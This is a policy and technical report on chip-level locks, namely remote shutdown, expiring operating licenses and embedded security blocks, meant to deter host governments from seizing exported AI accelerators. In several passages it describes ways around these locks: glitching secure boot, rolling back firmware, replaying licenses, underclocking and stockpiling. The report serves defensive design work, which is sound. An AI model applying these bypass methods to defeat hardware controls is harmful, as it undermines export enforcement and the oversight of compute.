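# Remote-Disable and License-Expiry Mechanisms for Exported AI Chips as a Deterrent to Seizure

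## Exported AI chips, seizure and the idea of a lock

Remote-disable and license-expiry mechanisms make a computer chip stop working, or work slowly, unless someone with authority over it allows it to run. Researchers have proposed them for accelerators, the chips that do the calculations used to train and run AI models, of which Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the most familiar example. A lock is any mechanism that restricts an accelerator in this way. Much of the interest in locks comes from a wish to enforce export controls, but they might also protect chips that an American company has lawfully sent abroad if the host, the government of the country where the chips are located, decides to seize them. A seizure is the taking of chips against the will of their owner or operator.

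AI accelerators are easy to seize because a large data center keeps tens of thousands of them in one building, which the host country's police could take over within a day. The exporting country can stop further sales, impose sanctions or go to court, but it cannot retrieve the chips, which can keep running during the dispute. The argument for a lock is that the host would have less to gain from seizing chips that soon stopped working.

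### The Humain and G42 approvals

On 19 November 2025, the US government cleared exports of Nvidia chips to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a Saudi AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s). Both must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the statement does not detail these requirements or mention a lock.

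Deliveries have begun. Humain's chief executive announced a first shipment at the end of December 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). The Emirati ambassador to Washington said in a May 2026 speech, published by the embassy as *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026), that a first batch had reached the UAE and more was on the way. The South China Morning Post identified that batch as Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Neither announcement gave a quantity, so it is unclear how far deliveries have progressed.

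G42's allotment supplies the first phase of a campus in Abu Dhabi, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025). *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page by the research group Epoch AI that tracks the part of the campus intended for OpenAI, was updated in November 2026. It projected that the first two buildings would start running in December 2026, together drawing 200 megawatts and costing $7.6 billion. The projection relies on a satellite image that was by then a year old, but it gives a sense of how concentrated the hardware is. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) put Humain's latest plan at about 27,000 GPUs for 84 megawatts, or roughly 3 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 35,000 GPUs would fill about one of the Abu Dhabi buildings, or two if Commerce was counting GB300 modules, which carry two GPUs each.

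American export rules have loosened since the approvals. A July 2026 regulation, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets UAE government agencies receive advanced AI chips without an export license, which is a government's permission to ship a product abroad. G42 and a related company, Core42, have the same privilege, but to keep it they must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Separate restrictions on certain users and uses still apply.

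A Gulf seizure would be more likely to hurt a foreign operator or tenant than a state-owned company. Riyadh has little need to seize chips from Humain, which its own sovereign fund owns. But 50 of Humain's planned 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). In the UAE, Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips in the OpenAI buildings, with OpenAI as the user. A host that evicted such tenants and used the machines itself would be seizing them from their operator, regardless of who legally owned them. Where a UAE ministry buys chips outright, there is nobody to seize them from, and a lock would only enforce the terms of sale. Both governments are close American partners, and the example is meant to show what a host could take, not to predict that either will take it.

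### Why seizure differs from smuggling

Most writing on chip locks concerns smuggling, the secret movement of chips to buyers who are not allowed to have them. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, describes a typical case. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Exporters and officials had no reliable way to find out who held the chips after the sale.

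Knowing where a chip is helps a great deal against smuggling. Location verification estimates this, usually from how long the chip's signed replies take to reach servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip between server and chip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, centers on such checks.

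After a seizure, even an accurate location report would add nothing useful, because the chips are in the same data hall as the day before and everyone already knows the address.

The host also has advantages that a smuggler lacks. It doesn't need to hide, and it can hold the building for years, put government laboratories to work and order local technicians to help. With thousands of identical chips, it can ruin dozens while looking for a bypass, meaning a way to make a locked chip work without authorization. The worst outcome for the exporter is a reusable bypass, one that takes a lot of work to find but little to apply to every other chip of the same model. A smuggling ring might also find one, especially with a state behind it, but a host is better equipped for the search.

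CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) warned that commercial versions of the relevant security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. As an intermediate step, it proposed making chips tamper-evident, so that any interference leaves a permanent mark. That could be enough where inspectors visit occasionally. But a host that has just seized a data center is unlikely to let inspectors in, and they would already know about the seizure. The hardware itself therefore has to resist tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls for protection against physical attack by opponents up to the level of a state, and treats it as an open research problem.

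### Three families of lock

The simplest lock to describe is remote shutdown, in which someone sends the chip a command to stop. After a seizure, this works only if the building still has a live network connection and the chip is still running software that will carry out the command. The host controls both, or soon will. If the owner hears of the raid early and has the command ready, it may get through before anyone disconnects the cables. After that, it has no effect.

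An expiring operating license (unrelated to an export license) is a digitally signed message that lets a chip run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. CNAS compared it to the product key that unlocks commercial software, with a security module in the chip that blocks operation once the key expires. In offline licensing, the chip checks its licenses itself, without a live connection, and stops when they run out. Some designs meter calculations instead of days, so the chip uses up its license as it works.

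With expiring licenses, the owner does not have to reach the chip after a seizure. The issuer, whoever holds the secret key that signs the licenses, stops signing new ones. The mechanism then depends on the chip's own defenses, which must keep an accurate count of time or work while the host controls the chip, reject forged and old licenses, and make the license check hard to remove from the circuit. The issuer must also refuse the host's demands for renewals, and the host must not have a stockpile of unexpired licenses.

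A location-triggered lock, which O'Gara and colleagues call geolocking, stops a chip when it is in a forbidden place or outside a permitted one. It is well suited to stopping smuggling but not seizure, because a seized chip that stays in its rack in Riyadh still satisfies a rule that it must be in Riyadh. The lock would stop the chips if the host moved them across a border, for instance to an ally's laboratory. It could also stop chips that stay put if they had to obtain fresh proof of their location periodically and shut down without it. In that case the deadline would provide the protection, and the host could meet it by allowing the location check. To stop the chips, the issuer would have to refuse renewal because the building had changed hands, which is a decision about an operating license and has little to do with location.

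### What happens when the cable is cut

A system fails open if it keeps working when authorization is missing, and fails closed if it stops. Suppose an excavator, the host country's soldiers or a missile cuts the only network cable into a data center in Abu Dhabi. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have repeatedly targeted Emirati data centers, the South China Morning Post reported, and by September 2026 the UAE was revising its plans for the whole 5-gigawatt campus because of the war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Whatever cuts the cable, the effect on the chips is the same, because messages stop arriving.

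If the network link is cut, accelerators with only a remote shutdown fail open: they keep running because the shutdown command can't reach them. This avoids an outage when a cable is cut by accident, but it makes the shutdown useless against a host that cuts the link while seizing the chips. Accelerators with expiring licenses fail closed after a delay, because they run until their licenses expire. If the licenses have twelve days left, a repair crew has that long to restore the link before the chips stop, and a host that has seized the building can use them for the same period.

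A chip cannot detect whether its license lapsed because of a seizure or an accident such as a cut cable, so any lock strict enough to hinder a host that seizes chips will sometimes restrict an innocent customer's chips too. Longer licenses give the customer more time to restore the connection, but they also let the host use seized chips for longer. Delivering renewals without the cable, such as by courier on a memory stick, reduces the problem for an honest operator, as does a lock that slows the chip instead of stopping it. Even with these measures, the lock makes the chips less reliable, and a customer who has the choice may prefer chips without it.

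### The security ideas behind a lock

All three families use a few standard techniques. Firmware is the low-level software, stored on a device, that starts the device and controls its hardware. Many locks would be implemented at least partly in firmware, because a maker can update firmware on chips it has already sold. But anyone who can install altered firmware can leave out the lock.

Public-key signatures help prevent a host from forging operating licenses for a chip. The signer has two mathematically linked numbers. The private key produces a signature on a message, and anyone can use the public key to check it. Working out the private key from the public one is infeasible in practice. A chip needs only the issuer's public key to check licenses, so a host that cuts the chip open and reads that key still cannot forge one. It would have to make the chip skip the check or accept a different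 key.

Secure boot uses signatures to check firmware. When the chip starts, a small piece of code that nobody can alter after manufacture runs the firmware only if it carries its maker's signature. Apple uses similar checks to keep unauthorized software off iPhones.

A chip can also hold a unique private key, which the maker installs during manufacture in circuits designed to use the key without revealing it. The chip can then sign messages that no other device could have signed. If an attacker extracts the key, however, an ordinary computer can impersonate that chip.

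A signature alone does not show when a message was signed, so someone could record a signed message and reuse it later. The usual fix is a nonce, a random number used once. The chip sends a new nonce with each request for an operating license and accepts only a license that contains it, so last month's license fails the check even though its signature is genuine.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware it runs. An outside party sends the chip a nonce, and the chip computes a short fingerprint of its firmware and signs both with its private key. According to CNAS, Google remotely checks the chips in its data centers in a similar way. Attestation informs the outside party but doesn't stop the chip from running by itself. A host that controls the building can ignore the request, and the chip will keep running unless a lock makes its permission to run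 depend on the answer.

Nvidia states that its GPUs contain no kill switch, so remote-disable and license-expiry locks for them are mostly designs and proposals. However, CNAS found in January 2024 that leading chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the features a lock would need, and that some firms sold hardware with operating licenses that could turn off particular functions. The chips mainly lacked resistance to physical attack, which CNAS thought leading companies could add with 18 months to four years of serious work. As a quicker but weaker step, CNAS suggested a firmware update that would put an early form of operating license on chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion.

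## How a time-limited operating license works

CNAS proposed the firmware update as a stopgap. Its main proposal, which prompted much of the policy interest in operating licenses, was a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where applicable, the chip had its own current operating license. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically. They could stop renewing it if the owner turned out to have acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement, or if the user refused a legally required check. RAND, another American research institute, proposed a similar mechanism in the same month, January 2024.

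Neither proposal gave much engineering detail. Three months later, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, set out a specific design for offline licensing. Petrie aimed for the simplest version that could work, one that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, if possible even to chips it had already sold. Petrie was mainly concerned with export controls and dangerous AI training, but noted that stolen chips would not run for long either.

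### The license and the check

In this design, a chip stores the issuer's public key, its own device ID and the number of the last license it used. The public key is part of the firmware file, so if a host replaced the key with its own, the file would no longer match the maker's signature and secure boot would not run it. The device ID and license number are in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off.

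The license itself is a small file with four parts:

- Device ID: the one chip that may use the license.
- License ID: a serial number, higher than that of any earlier license for the same chip.
- Usage allowance: the number of clock cycles for which the chip may run. Petrie's sample license allows a quadrillion (10^15).
- Signature: a value that the issuer computes from the other three parts with its private key.

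A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. At two billion cycles per second, a round figure for a modern GPU, the sample license would last 500,000 seconds, or just under six days. A host can't increase the allowance, because any change to the file invalidates its signature.

To obtain a license, the operator reads the device ID from the chip and sends it to the issuer, along with any details the issuer requests about the owner, location and purpose. The issuer signs a license and sends it back, and the operator loads it onto the chip. Petrie suggested that isolated data centers could make this exchange by email.

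The check runs after secure boot and again whenever the allowance runs out:

```
meter = 0                               # at every power-on

at start-up, or when meter reaches 0:
    halt all computation
    find the lowest-numbered stored license L for which
        L.signature is valid under issuer_public_key
        L.device_id = this chip's device ID
        L.license_id > last_used_id
        L.allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example)
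    if there is none:
        report an error, request a license and wait
    otherwise:
        last_used_id = L.license_id     # saved in secure memory
        meter = meter + L.allowance
        resume computation

during computation:
    meter = meter - clock cycles elapsed
```

The chip saves the license number before it adds to the meter, so a license already counts as used when it unlocks the chip. Stored licenses have to be used in order, because a chip that used license 43 first would then reject 41 and 42.

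When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license. If it finds one, work resumes after a brief pause, which is why Petrie recommended storing several. If it finds none, the chip cannot compute until someone supplies a valid license. Expiry does not damage the hardware, so an owner who recovered seized chips could use them again, and an issuer could offer to renew licenses as part of a settlement.

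A chip that loses power also loses any time left on its license. To preserve that time, it would need memory that it could constantly update but the host could not alter, which Petrie's minimal design does not include. An honest operator who restarts a chip two days into a six-day license therefore loses the remaining four days. A host that cuts the power during a raid also loses the remaining time, although any unused licenses in storage will still work.

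### The hardware features it depends on

Petrie rated a few security features as highly important, including firmware verification by secure boot. Without it, the host could remove the license check.

Verification alone would not stop the host from installing firmware released before licensing existed, because the maker signed that firmware too and secure boot would accept it as genuine. Rollback protection prevents this with a number in the chip's memory, which Petrie called a ratchet, that can be raised but never lowered. The chip will not run firmware with a version number below the ratchet. If licensing arrives in version 20 and the owner raises the ratchet to 20, version 19 will no longer start. New chips could leave the factory with the ratchet already raised. On chips in the field, the owner has to install the update and raise the ratchet, and the issuer would want an attestation confirming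 that this had happened.

The ratchet doesn't protect against flaws discovered later. Suppose version 23 contains a mistake that lets users avoid the license check, and the maker corrects it in version 24. A chip whose ratchet is still at 23 can run the faulty version indefinitely. CNAS wanted its security module to force users to install such corrections, which would help while the owner was still in charge. A host that has seized the building won't install them, so the chips keep every flaw they had on the day of the seizure.

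The design also needs non-volatile memory that an attacker can't easily change, partly to hold the device ID. If chips had no device ID, or the host could rewrite it, one license would unlock thousands of chips. The ID doesn't have to be secret, and the owner must be able to read it to request a license. Petrie proposed that a chip without an ID generate a random one and store it in the secure memory.

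Petrie rated attestation of the firmware version and of license use, tamper protection, and redundant meters as being of medium importance. If a chip had only one meter, someone could tamper with the meter's wiring to make the chip undercount its work. A chip with several clocks can compare them and discard its remaining allowance if they disagree. The firmware also has to compare the meter with the allowance often, and Petrie suggested tying that comparison to operations the chip can't avoid. A later section considers how well these measures would survive a host with laboratory equipment.

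Public information on the security features of AI chips is scarce. Petrie relied mainly on an Nvidia product brief for the H100 NVL, a data-center GPU. According to the brief, a device called the CEC authenticates the GPU's firmware before letting the GPU start and supports rollback protection. Rollback protection requires secure memory to store the minimum allowed firmware version, so Petrie inferred that the H100 had such memory. It was unclear how much of that memory was free to record used licenses.

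### Blocking the reuse of old licenses

The host can copy a license file. The rising license number is meant to prevent reuse of those copies, but it works only if the host can't change the chip's record of the last number used. If that record were in ordinary flash memory, the host could save the memory's contents, load license 41, run the chip until the allowance ran out, restore the saved contents and load license 41 again. Signing the record wouldn't help, since the restored version would still have a valid signature.

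Petrie's preferred solution was to use eFuses, tiny links that the chip can blow but not restore. Many chips already use them for the firmware ratchet, but Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits are left to spare. If each license uses one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits can accept 100 licenses, so each would have to last about 18 days to cover five years. With 30 spare bits, each would have to last two months. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie 2025), a later paper on locks built into a chip's circuits, estimates that daily licenses would need around 2,000 bits. A shortage of fuses therefore pushes the issuer toward longer licenses, which could let a host that seized the building use the chips for longer before they stopped working.

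Alternatively, the chip can request a license with a new nonce each time it starts, so it doesn't need a permanent record of past licenses. A repeated nonce would let an old license work again, but repeats are not a practical concern with 128-bit nonces. Petrie calculated that even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance of a new nonce matching an earlier one would be about one in 10^25.

Nonces burden legitimate operators because a chip can't start from a license prepared in advance. After a power failure, a site with 35,000 accelerators needs 35,000 new signatures before it can resume work. If the failure also took down the network, the site has to wait or send the requests by another route. The same requirement applies to the host after a seizure, so every chip that loses power stays off until the issuer agrees to sign for it.

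### Counting days or counting work

The most obvious kind of license would have an end date, but an accelerator has no trustworthy way to tell the date. Its internal clocks can measure how long it has been running, but they stop when the power goes off, so the chip then has to get the date from the server around it. After a seizure, the host controls that server and can set it to any date. A battery-powered clock would keep running, but the host could remove the battery or tamper with the clock unless both were inside a protected enclosure.

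Signed messages from a time server outside the country don't solve the problem by themselves. A genuine message dated 1 June proves that 1 June has arrived, but if the host blocks all later messages, the chip cannot verify that June has ended. The designer could make the chip stop whenever a fresh time message fails to arrive, but the time message would then serve the same function as a license renewal.

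Commercial software licensing can rely on a server to keep track of time. NVIDIA (2025) describes such a server for its virtual-GPU software, which lets virtual machines use a data-center GPU. If a virtual machine shuts down without returning its license, the server makes the license available to others after seven days. A host country that had seized such a server would have a strong reason to falsify its date, which an ordinary customer has little reason to do.

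For these reasons, most license designs for accelerators measure use. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on the RAND report, list many things a chip could count, including hours switched on, energy, multiplications and data moved to memory. GPUs already track many of these. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they come closest to hours of use, a measure that a regulator can easily write into a rule.

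Suppose a license allows each chip 720 hours at full load, and the meter counts calculations. A chip would use up the license in 30 days at full load, 60 days at half load, or 300 days at a tenth of full load. The total amount of computing is the same at any speed, and for 35,000 chips it comes to 25.2 million chip-hours at full load. By running the chips slowly, however, the host could keep a few important services going for most of a year while its engineers looked for a bypass or its diplomats negotiated.

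A meter that counts clock cycles keeps counting while the chip is idle, so leaving the chip idle half the time does little to extend the license unless the clock also slows down. But operators can lower a GPU's clock speed, and at half speed the license again lasts 60 days. If the meter instead counted ticks of a separate, fixed-rate clock, it would measure how long the chip was switched on. The host couldn't extend the license by running the chip more slowly, and switching the chip off would forfeit the time remaining.

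A chip with a fixed-rate clock could use a nonce to enforce an approximate end date without knowing the date. The chip would start a 30-day countdown when it generated the nonce, and the license would let it run until the countdown ended. If the host switched the chip off, the nonce and the countdown would both be lost and the license would no longer work. The designers would still have to prevent the host from slowing the clock, which is difficult against an opponent with physical access, but easier than building a clock that must also keep running without power.

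Stockpiling gives the host more computing as well as more time. If licenses are simply files, an operator could request twelve 720-hour licenses for each chip and save them, and whoever seized the building would have almost a year of computing at full load. Petrie proposed that the issuer sign new licenses only after receiving an attestation that the chip had used its earlier ones. If the issuer allowed one license in use and one spare, the host would get at most 60 days at full load, or 120 at half load. The host could also run the site in shifts, leaving some chips off with their spare licenses unused while others worked. Nonces would prevent that, because nobody can prepare a license for a chip that hasn't yet generated its request. How much authorization to grant at a time is mostly the issuer's decision, which a later section discusses.

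### Stopping the chip or slowing it down

Petrie's firmware stops the chip from operating when the license expires. O'Gara and colleagues describe milder options, in which the chip continues at reduced capacity or loses only one ability, such as fast transfers to memory. They point out that secure boot is already an extreme version of the same idea, since it prevents a chip with unauthorized firmware from starting.

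Nvidia's virtual-GPU software enforces its licenses gradually. An unlicensed GPU starts at full capability and then loses performance in stages, the first after 20 minutes, according to Nvidia's documentation for version 16 of the software. Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference* lists the eventual restrictions: the GPU can draw no more than three frames per second, some applications fail to run properly, and CUDA, the Nvidia platform on which most AI software for its GPUs relies, stops working. An expired license would therefore make an office worker's screen very slow but stop AI training entirely.

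A lock on accelerators would probably need to make a similar distinction. If expired chips ran at a tenth of their speed, a hospital that depended on them might keep an essential service going through a network failure. But a host that had seized 35,000 chips would have the equivalent of 3,500 indefinitely, which might still make the seizure worthwhile. Restricting the links between chips could be a better compromise, because training a large model requires thousands of accelerators to exchange data constantly, while many smaller jobs need only one or a few. The host could still run those smaller jobs, however, including running existing models, which may be what it wanted the chips for. O'Gara and colleagues also caution that researchers need to learn more about how users could get around such limits on current chips.

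### Chip licenses already on the market

O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a chip-licensing system already in commercial use, the kind of precedent that CNAS cited. On Demand covered features that Intel had built into its Xeon server processors but left switched off, including circuits that speed up data movement. Intel sold the features as a one-time activation or as a pay-per-use service through companies such as HPE and Lenovo.

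The license format, which Intel (2022) documented publicly, is close to Petrie's. Each license contains its type, a 64-bit ID, the inventory number of a particular processor and the features the license unlocks. The processor keeps a count of licenses that can only increase. For metering, it counts the time it has been powered up, by default in one-second steps. It can also give an outside party signed evidence of its license and meter records. Intel included warnings for when the license memory had reached 50, 75 and 90 percent of its permitted updates, a constraint much like the one Petrie faced with fuses.

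On Demand is good evidence that a manufacturer can build license checks and meters into processors and sell them in ordinary servers. It is much weaker evidence that such checks would hold after a seizure. A Xeon without a license still worked and lacked only the extra features, so a customer had little reason to break the check and risk its relationship with the supplier.

Intel also seems to have given up on the program. TechSpot reported that Intel archived the project's public software repository on 10 November 2025, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* found no sign of On Demand on the newer Xeon 6 processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, many server customers had disliked the idea from the start because they felt Intel was charging them twice for parts already inside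 the processors they had bought. Buyers of a licensed accelerator would have a stronger complaint, since they would pay for the whole chip and still need someone else's continuing permission to use it.

A closer comparison may be digital rights management, the technology that film and game publishers use to control copying. An online commentary by struct (2024) observed that the CNAS and RAND proposals were very similar to it in design and enforcement. In both cases the device has to enforce a rule against the person who holds it. The issuer of licenses for seized chips could not rely on that person's cooperation, the way Intel mostly could with its customers.

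### The one-year estimate

Petrie thought existing chips with the necessary features could support offline licensing within a year. A proof of concept might take three months and a more robust version six, and a stronger hardware-based system might follow in two to four years. Licensing looked simpler to build than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced for gaming GPUs in 2021, because licensing firmware doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of workload. Petrie acknowledged that these time estimates were rough, since the amount of work depends on chip details that makers don't publish.

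Thirty-two months later, no manufacturer appears to have released such an update for its accelerators. The estimate could still be right, because it covered only how long the engineering would take once a company decided to build the update. Petrie expected that companies might need an incentive to do so, such as permission to sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. Owners of existing chips would also need a reason to install the update, and Petrie suggested making installation a condition of easier export approvals or of the warranty. To protect against seizure, the update must be installed before relations with the host deteriorate, because nobody can make a host install it on chips it has already taken.

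Policy proposals still include offline licensing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends firmware that makes chips periodically confirm to a trusted authority that they haven't been tampered with. This would make stolen chips less useful over the long term, though the security is not expected to be perfect. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists offline licensing among the features that could qualify a chip for a security certification and exempt it from broader export controls.

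Near-term proposals have concentrated on learning where chips are and who has them. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* looks about one year ahead and covers ways to verify compliance with export rules. Location checks could come in a firmware update, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, which quotes Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, as saying that they wouldn't be much work for Nvidia. Customers would also find location checks easier to accept than a license, because a chip that fails to report its location can keep running.

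Petrie wrote in 2025 that the firmware design has single points of failure, and that a sophisticated physical attack on one of them could defeat the whole lock. Petrie's newer proposal uses hardware instead, repeating the license check in thousands of places across the chip.

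## Locks built into the chip's circuits and housing

A firmware lock usually checks the license in one place and relies on secure boot to prevent removal of that check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common physical attack on secure boot. The attacker installs altered firmware, then disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the moment when secure boot checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without protection against such glitches, secure boot can wrongly accept the altered firmware, and the chip starts without checking for a license. Designers can repeat the signature check or add glitch detectors, but the attacker still has only one mechanism to defeat.

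Besides spreading the check across the chip, designers could seal it in a housing with a separate processor that controls the chip and sensors that detect a break-in.

### The security block

In Petrie's 2025 paper on embedded off-switches, the basic unit is the security block, a small circuit that does one simple job the chip can't do without, and stops doing it when its authorization runs out. Each block works independently, in six steps:

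1. When the power comes on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero and blocks its part of the chip's work.
2. It generates a random 128-bit nonce.
3. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them out, probably through the chip's owner, to the issuer.
4. The issuer signs a license for each nonce and sends the licenses back.
5. The block checks the signature on its license and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to its allowance.
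6. Each operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops.

The nonce comes from a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that continuously switches back and forth. Electrical noise makes its timing slightly irregular, which supplies the randomness. One published design needs only about 70 transistors. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness to make it harder for a host to force repeated nonces.

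Most of the block is the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie chose ECDSA, a widely used signature method, because engineers have already built it with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or fewer than 40,000 transistors at four per gate. The block stores no secrets that a host could extract. The manufacturer permanently wires the issuer's public key into the circuit, whereas the firmware design kept it in a file.

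Each block can control a very simple job. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that sends a packet of data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Other blocks might add numbers. When a block stops, data doesn't reach its destination or additions fail, and the chip's results become useless. The transistors that do this work would sit right beside those that check the license, so anyone trying to remove the check would risk breaking the chip.

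As with the firmware design, a host could make the allowance last longer by running seized chips slowly, but would lose it whenever the power went off.

### Why a chip would need thousands of them

Because a skilled laboratory might well disable one security block, Petrie proposes using so many that disabling them one by one becomes impractical. To use the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits around them. Petrie argues that thousands of separate blocks reverse the attacker's usual advantage in computer security, which is needing to succeed only once.

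The blocks would take up little chip area. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Petrie did not estimate how much the blocks would increase power use or slow the chip. Checking signatures should have little effect on either, since each block does it only once per license. The counters and switches would operate all the time, however, and Petrie proposes placing them where signals already arrive earlier than needed. Fitting thousands of blocks into a layout could still complicate the design.

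Renewals would become a larger task for the issuer. With 10,000 nonces per chip, it would have to sign 350 million licenses at every renewal for a site with 35,000 chips. Petrie estimates the nonces at about 10 kilobytes per chip, but at 16 bytes each they would take up 160 kilobytes. Operators of isolated data centers may object to sending out so much random-looking data, because it could conceal stolen information.

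The blocks could also make chips less reliable. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing and disabling its part of the chip, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one failure. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work, and expects manufacturers to manage the risk as they do for the many other ready-made circuits in a modern chip.

Using many blocks protects best against attacks that must be repeated on each one, such as editing the circuit with an ion beam. It protects much less against a flaw that all the blocks share. If a design mistake let an attacker increase the allowance without a license, the same method would work on all 10,000 blocks. A stolen signing key would be worse, since the thief could issue valid licenses. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several independently designed kinds of block on each chip and using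 different keys for different batches of chips.

One suggested alternative uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives the issuer a copy. Each nonce picks out 50 of the bits, and a valid license must contain them. With around 100 licenses over five years, the issuer would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. A forger would then know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the rest, which could take 2^25 attempts, or about 34 million. At one attempt per second, that is roughly a year. The forger would need less time if the block allowed repeated requests for new nonces, because some nonces would pick out mostly bits the forger already knew.

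Petrie designed the system mainly to stop a well-funded private group, such as a secret billion-dollar project, from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Petrie uses the term "ambitious" threat model for a state that works openly on chips it holds. Seizure by a host government falls into this harder category, and a later section covers what such a government could do.

### What engineers have built and simulated

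Petrie's paper describes a design, with no prototype or simulation. Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and rated hardware off-switches as requiring research and development, the category for technically plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. Work published in 2026 has tested some of the parts.

The design closest to a single security block is in Forzani's (2026) Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*. Forzani wrote a kill switch in the code that engineers use to specify circuits, added it to two small GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and confirmed that it accepted genuine commands and rejected repeated ones. Checking a command took about 1,376 clock cycles, or around a microsecond at the speed of a data-center GPU. The cryptographic circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's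 area. This is consistent with Petrie's estimate for one block, which works out to half a millionth of an H100's transistors, although the two designs use different cryptography.

Forzani's switch shuts the chip down remotely, so a host could keep the command from reaching it. The switch also relies on a secret key stored on the chip, which a host could try to extract. Petrie's block avoids both problems in theory, but nobody has shown thousands of these blocks working together inside a large accelerator.

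An expired chip could be slowed down instead of stopped, and other Princeton research has simulated ways to do this. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 running parts of language models while restricting its L2 cache, a store of recently used data shared by the whole chip. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by 80 percent when the chip was processing a prompt, but by only 3 percent when it was generating an answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced performance by 3 percent during prompt processing and 80 percent during generation. A lock meant to slow all use of a language model would therefore need to combine controls like these.

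Each control would require little circuitry, at most about 10,000 flip-flops, which each store one bit. But Ma and Forzani wanted to restrain misbehaving AI systems, and assumed nobody could alter the chip's circuits.

### Earlier schemes for locking chips

Chip designers were working on remote activation long before anyone proposed it for AI accelerators. By the 2000s, many of them sent their designs to outside factories, which could secretly make extra chips and sell them. Hardware metering was meant to let designers track every chip made from their designs. In its active form, each new chip was locked and had its own identifier. The factory had to send the identifier to the designer, who returned a code that activated only that chip.

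In logic locking, the designer adds extra gates to a chip's circuit so that it gives wrong answers unless someone loads a secret key. EPIC, a scheme that Roy, Koushanfar and Markov published in 2008, combined logic locking with remote activation. A factory could still make extra chips, but it could not sell them as working parts without the designer's help.

Researchers have defeated many of these schemes. In 2015, Subramanyan, Ray and Malik showed that someone with the circuit's layout and one activated chip could often work out the key by choosing test inputs that each eliminated many wrong keys. Other researchers designed locks to resist this method, but different attacks defeated several of them, including some that found and removed the added gates.

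Metering addressed a different problem from seizure. Legitimate buyers received permanently activated chips, so a host that seized one could keep using it. Embedded off-switches require repeated authorization, and because each license fits only one nonce, there is no permanent unlocking key for an attacker to work out. But like logic locking, they need the lock to be so entangled with the ordinary circuits that nobody can cut it out. The history of logic locking is a reason to doubt any claim to have achieved this until outsiders have tried to remove the lock.

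Researchers have since applied logic locking to AI accelerators, though to protect the models that run on them rather than the chips. *LLA* (2025) locks generative models partly by adding a module to the accelerator that multiplies data by a secret key matrix. This could make a stolen model less useful on other hardware, but it would help less against a host that had also seized the accelerator and its key.

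### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, keep the check in one place and try to make that place very hard to reach. The idea came from David "davidad" Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) set out an early version. The agency commissioned a fuller study from the same group, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025).

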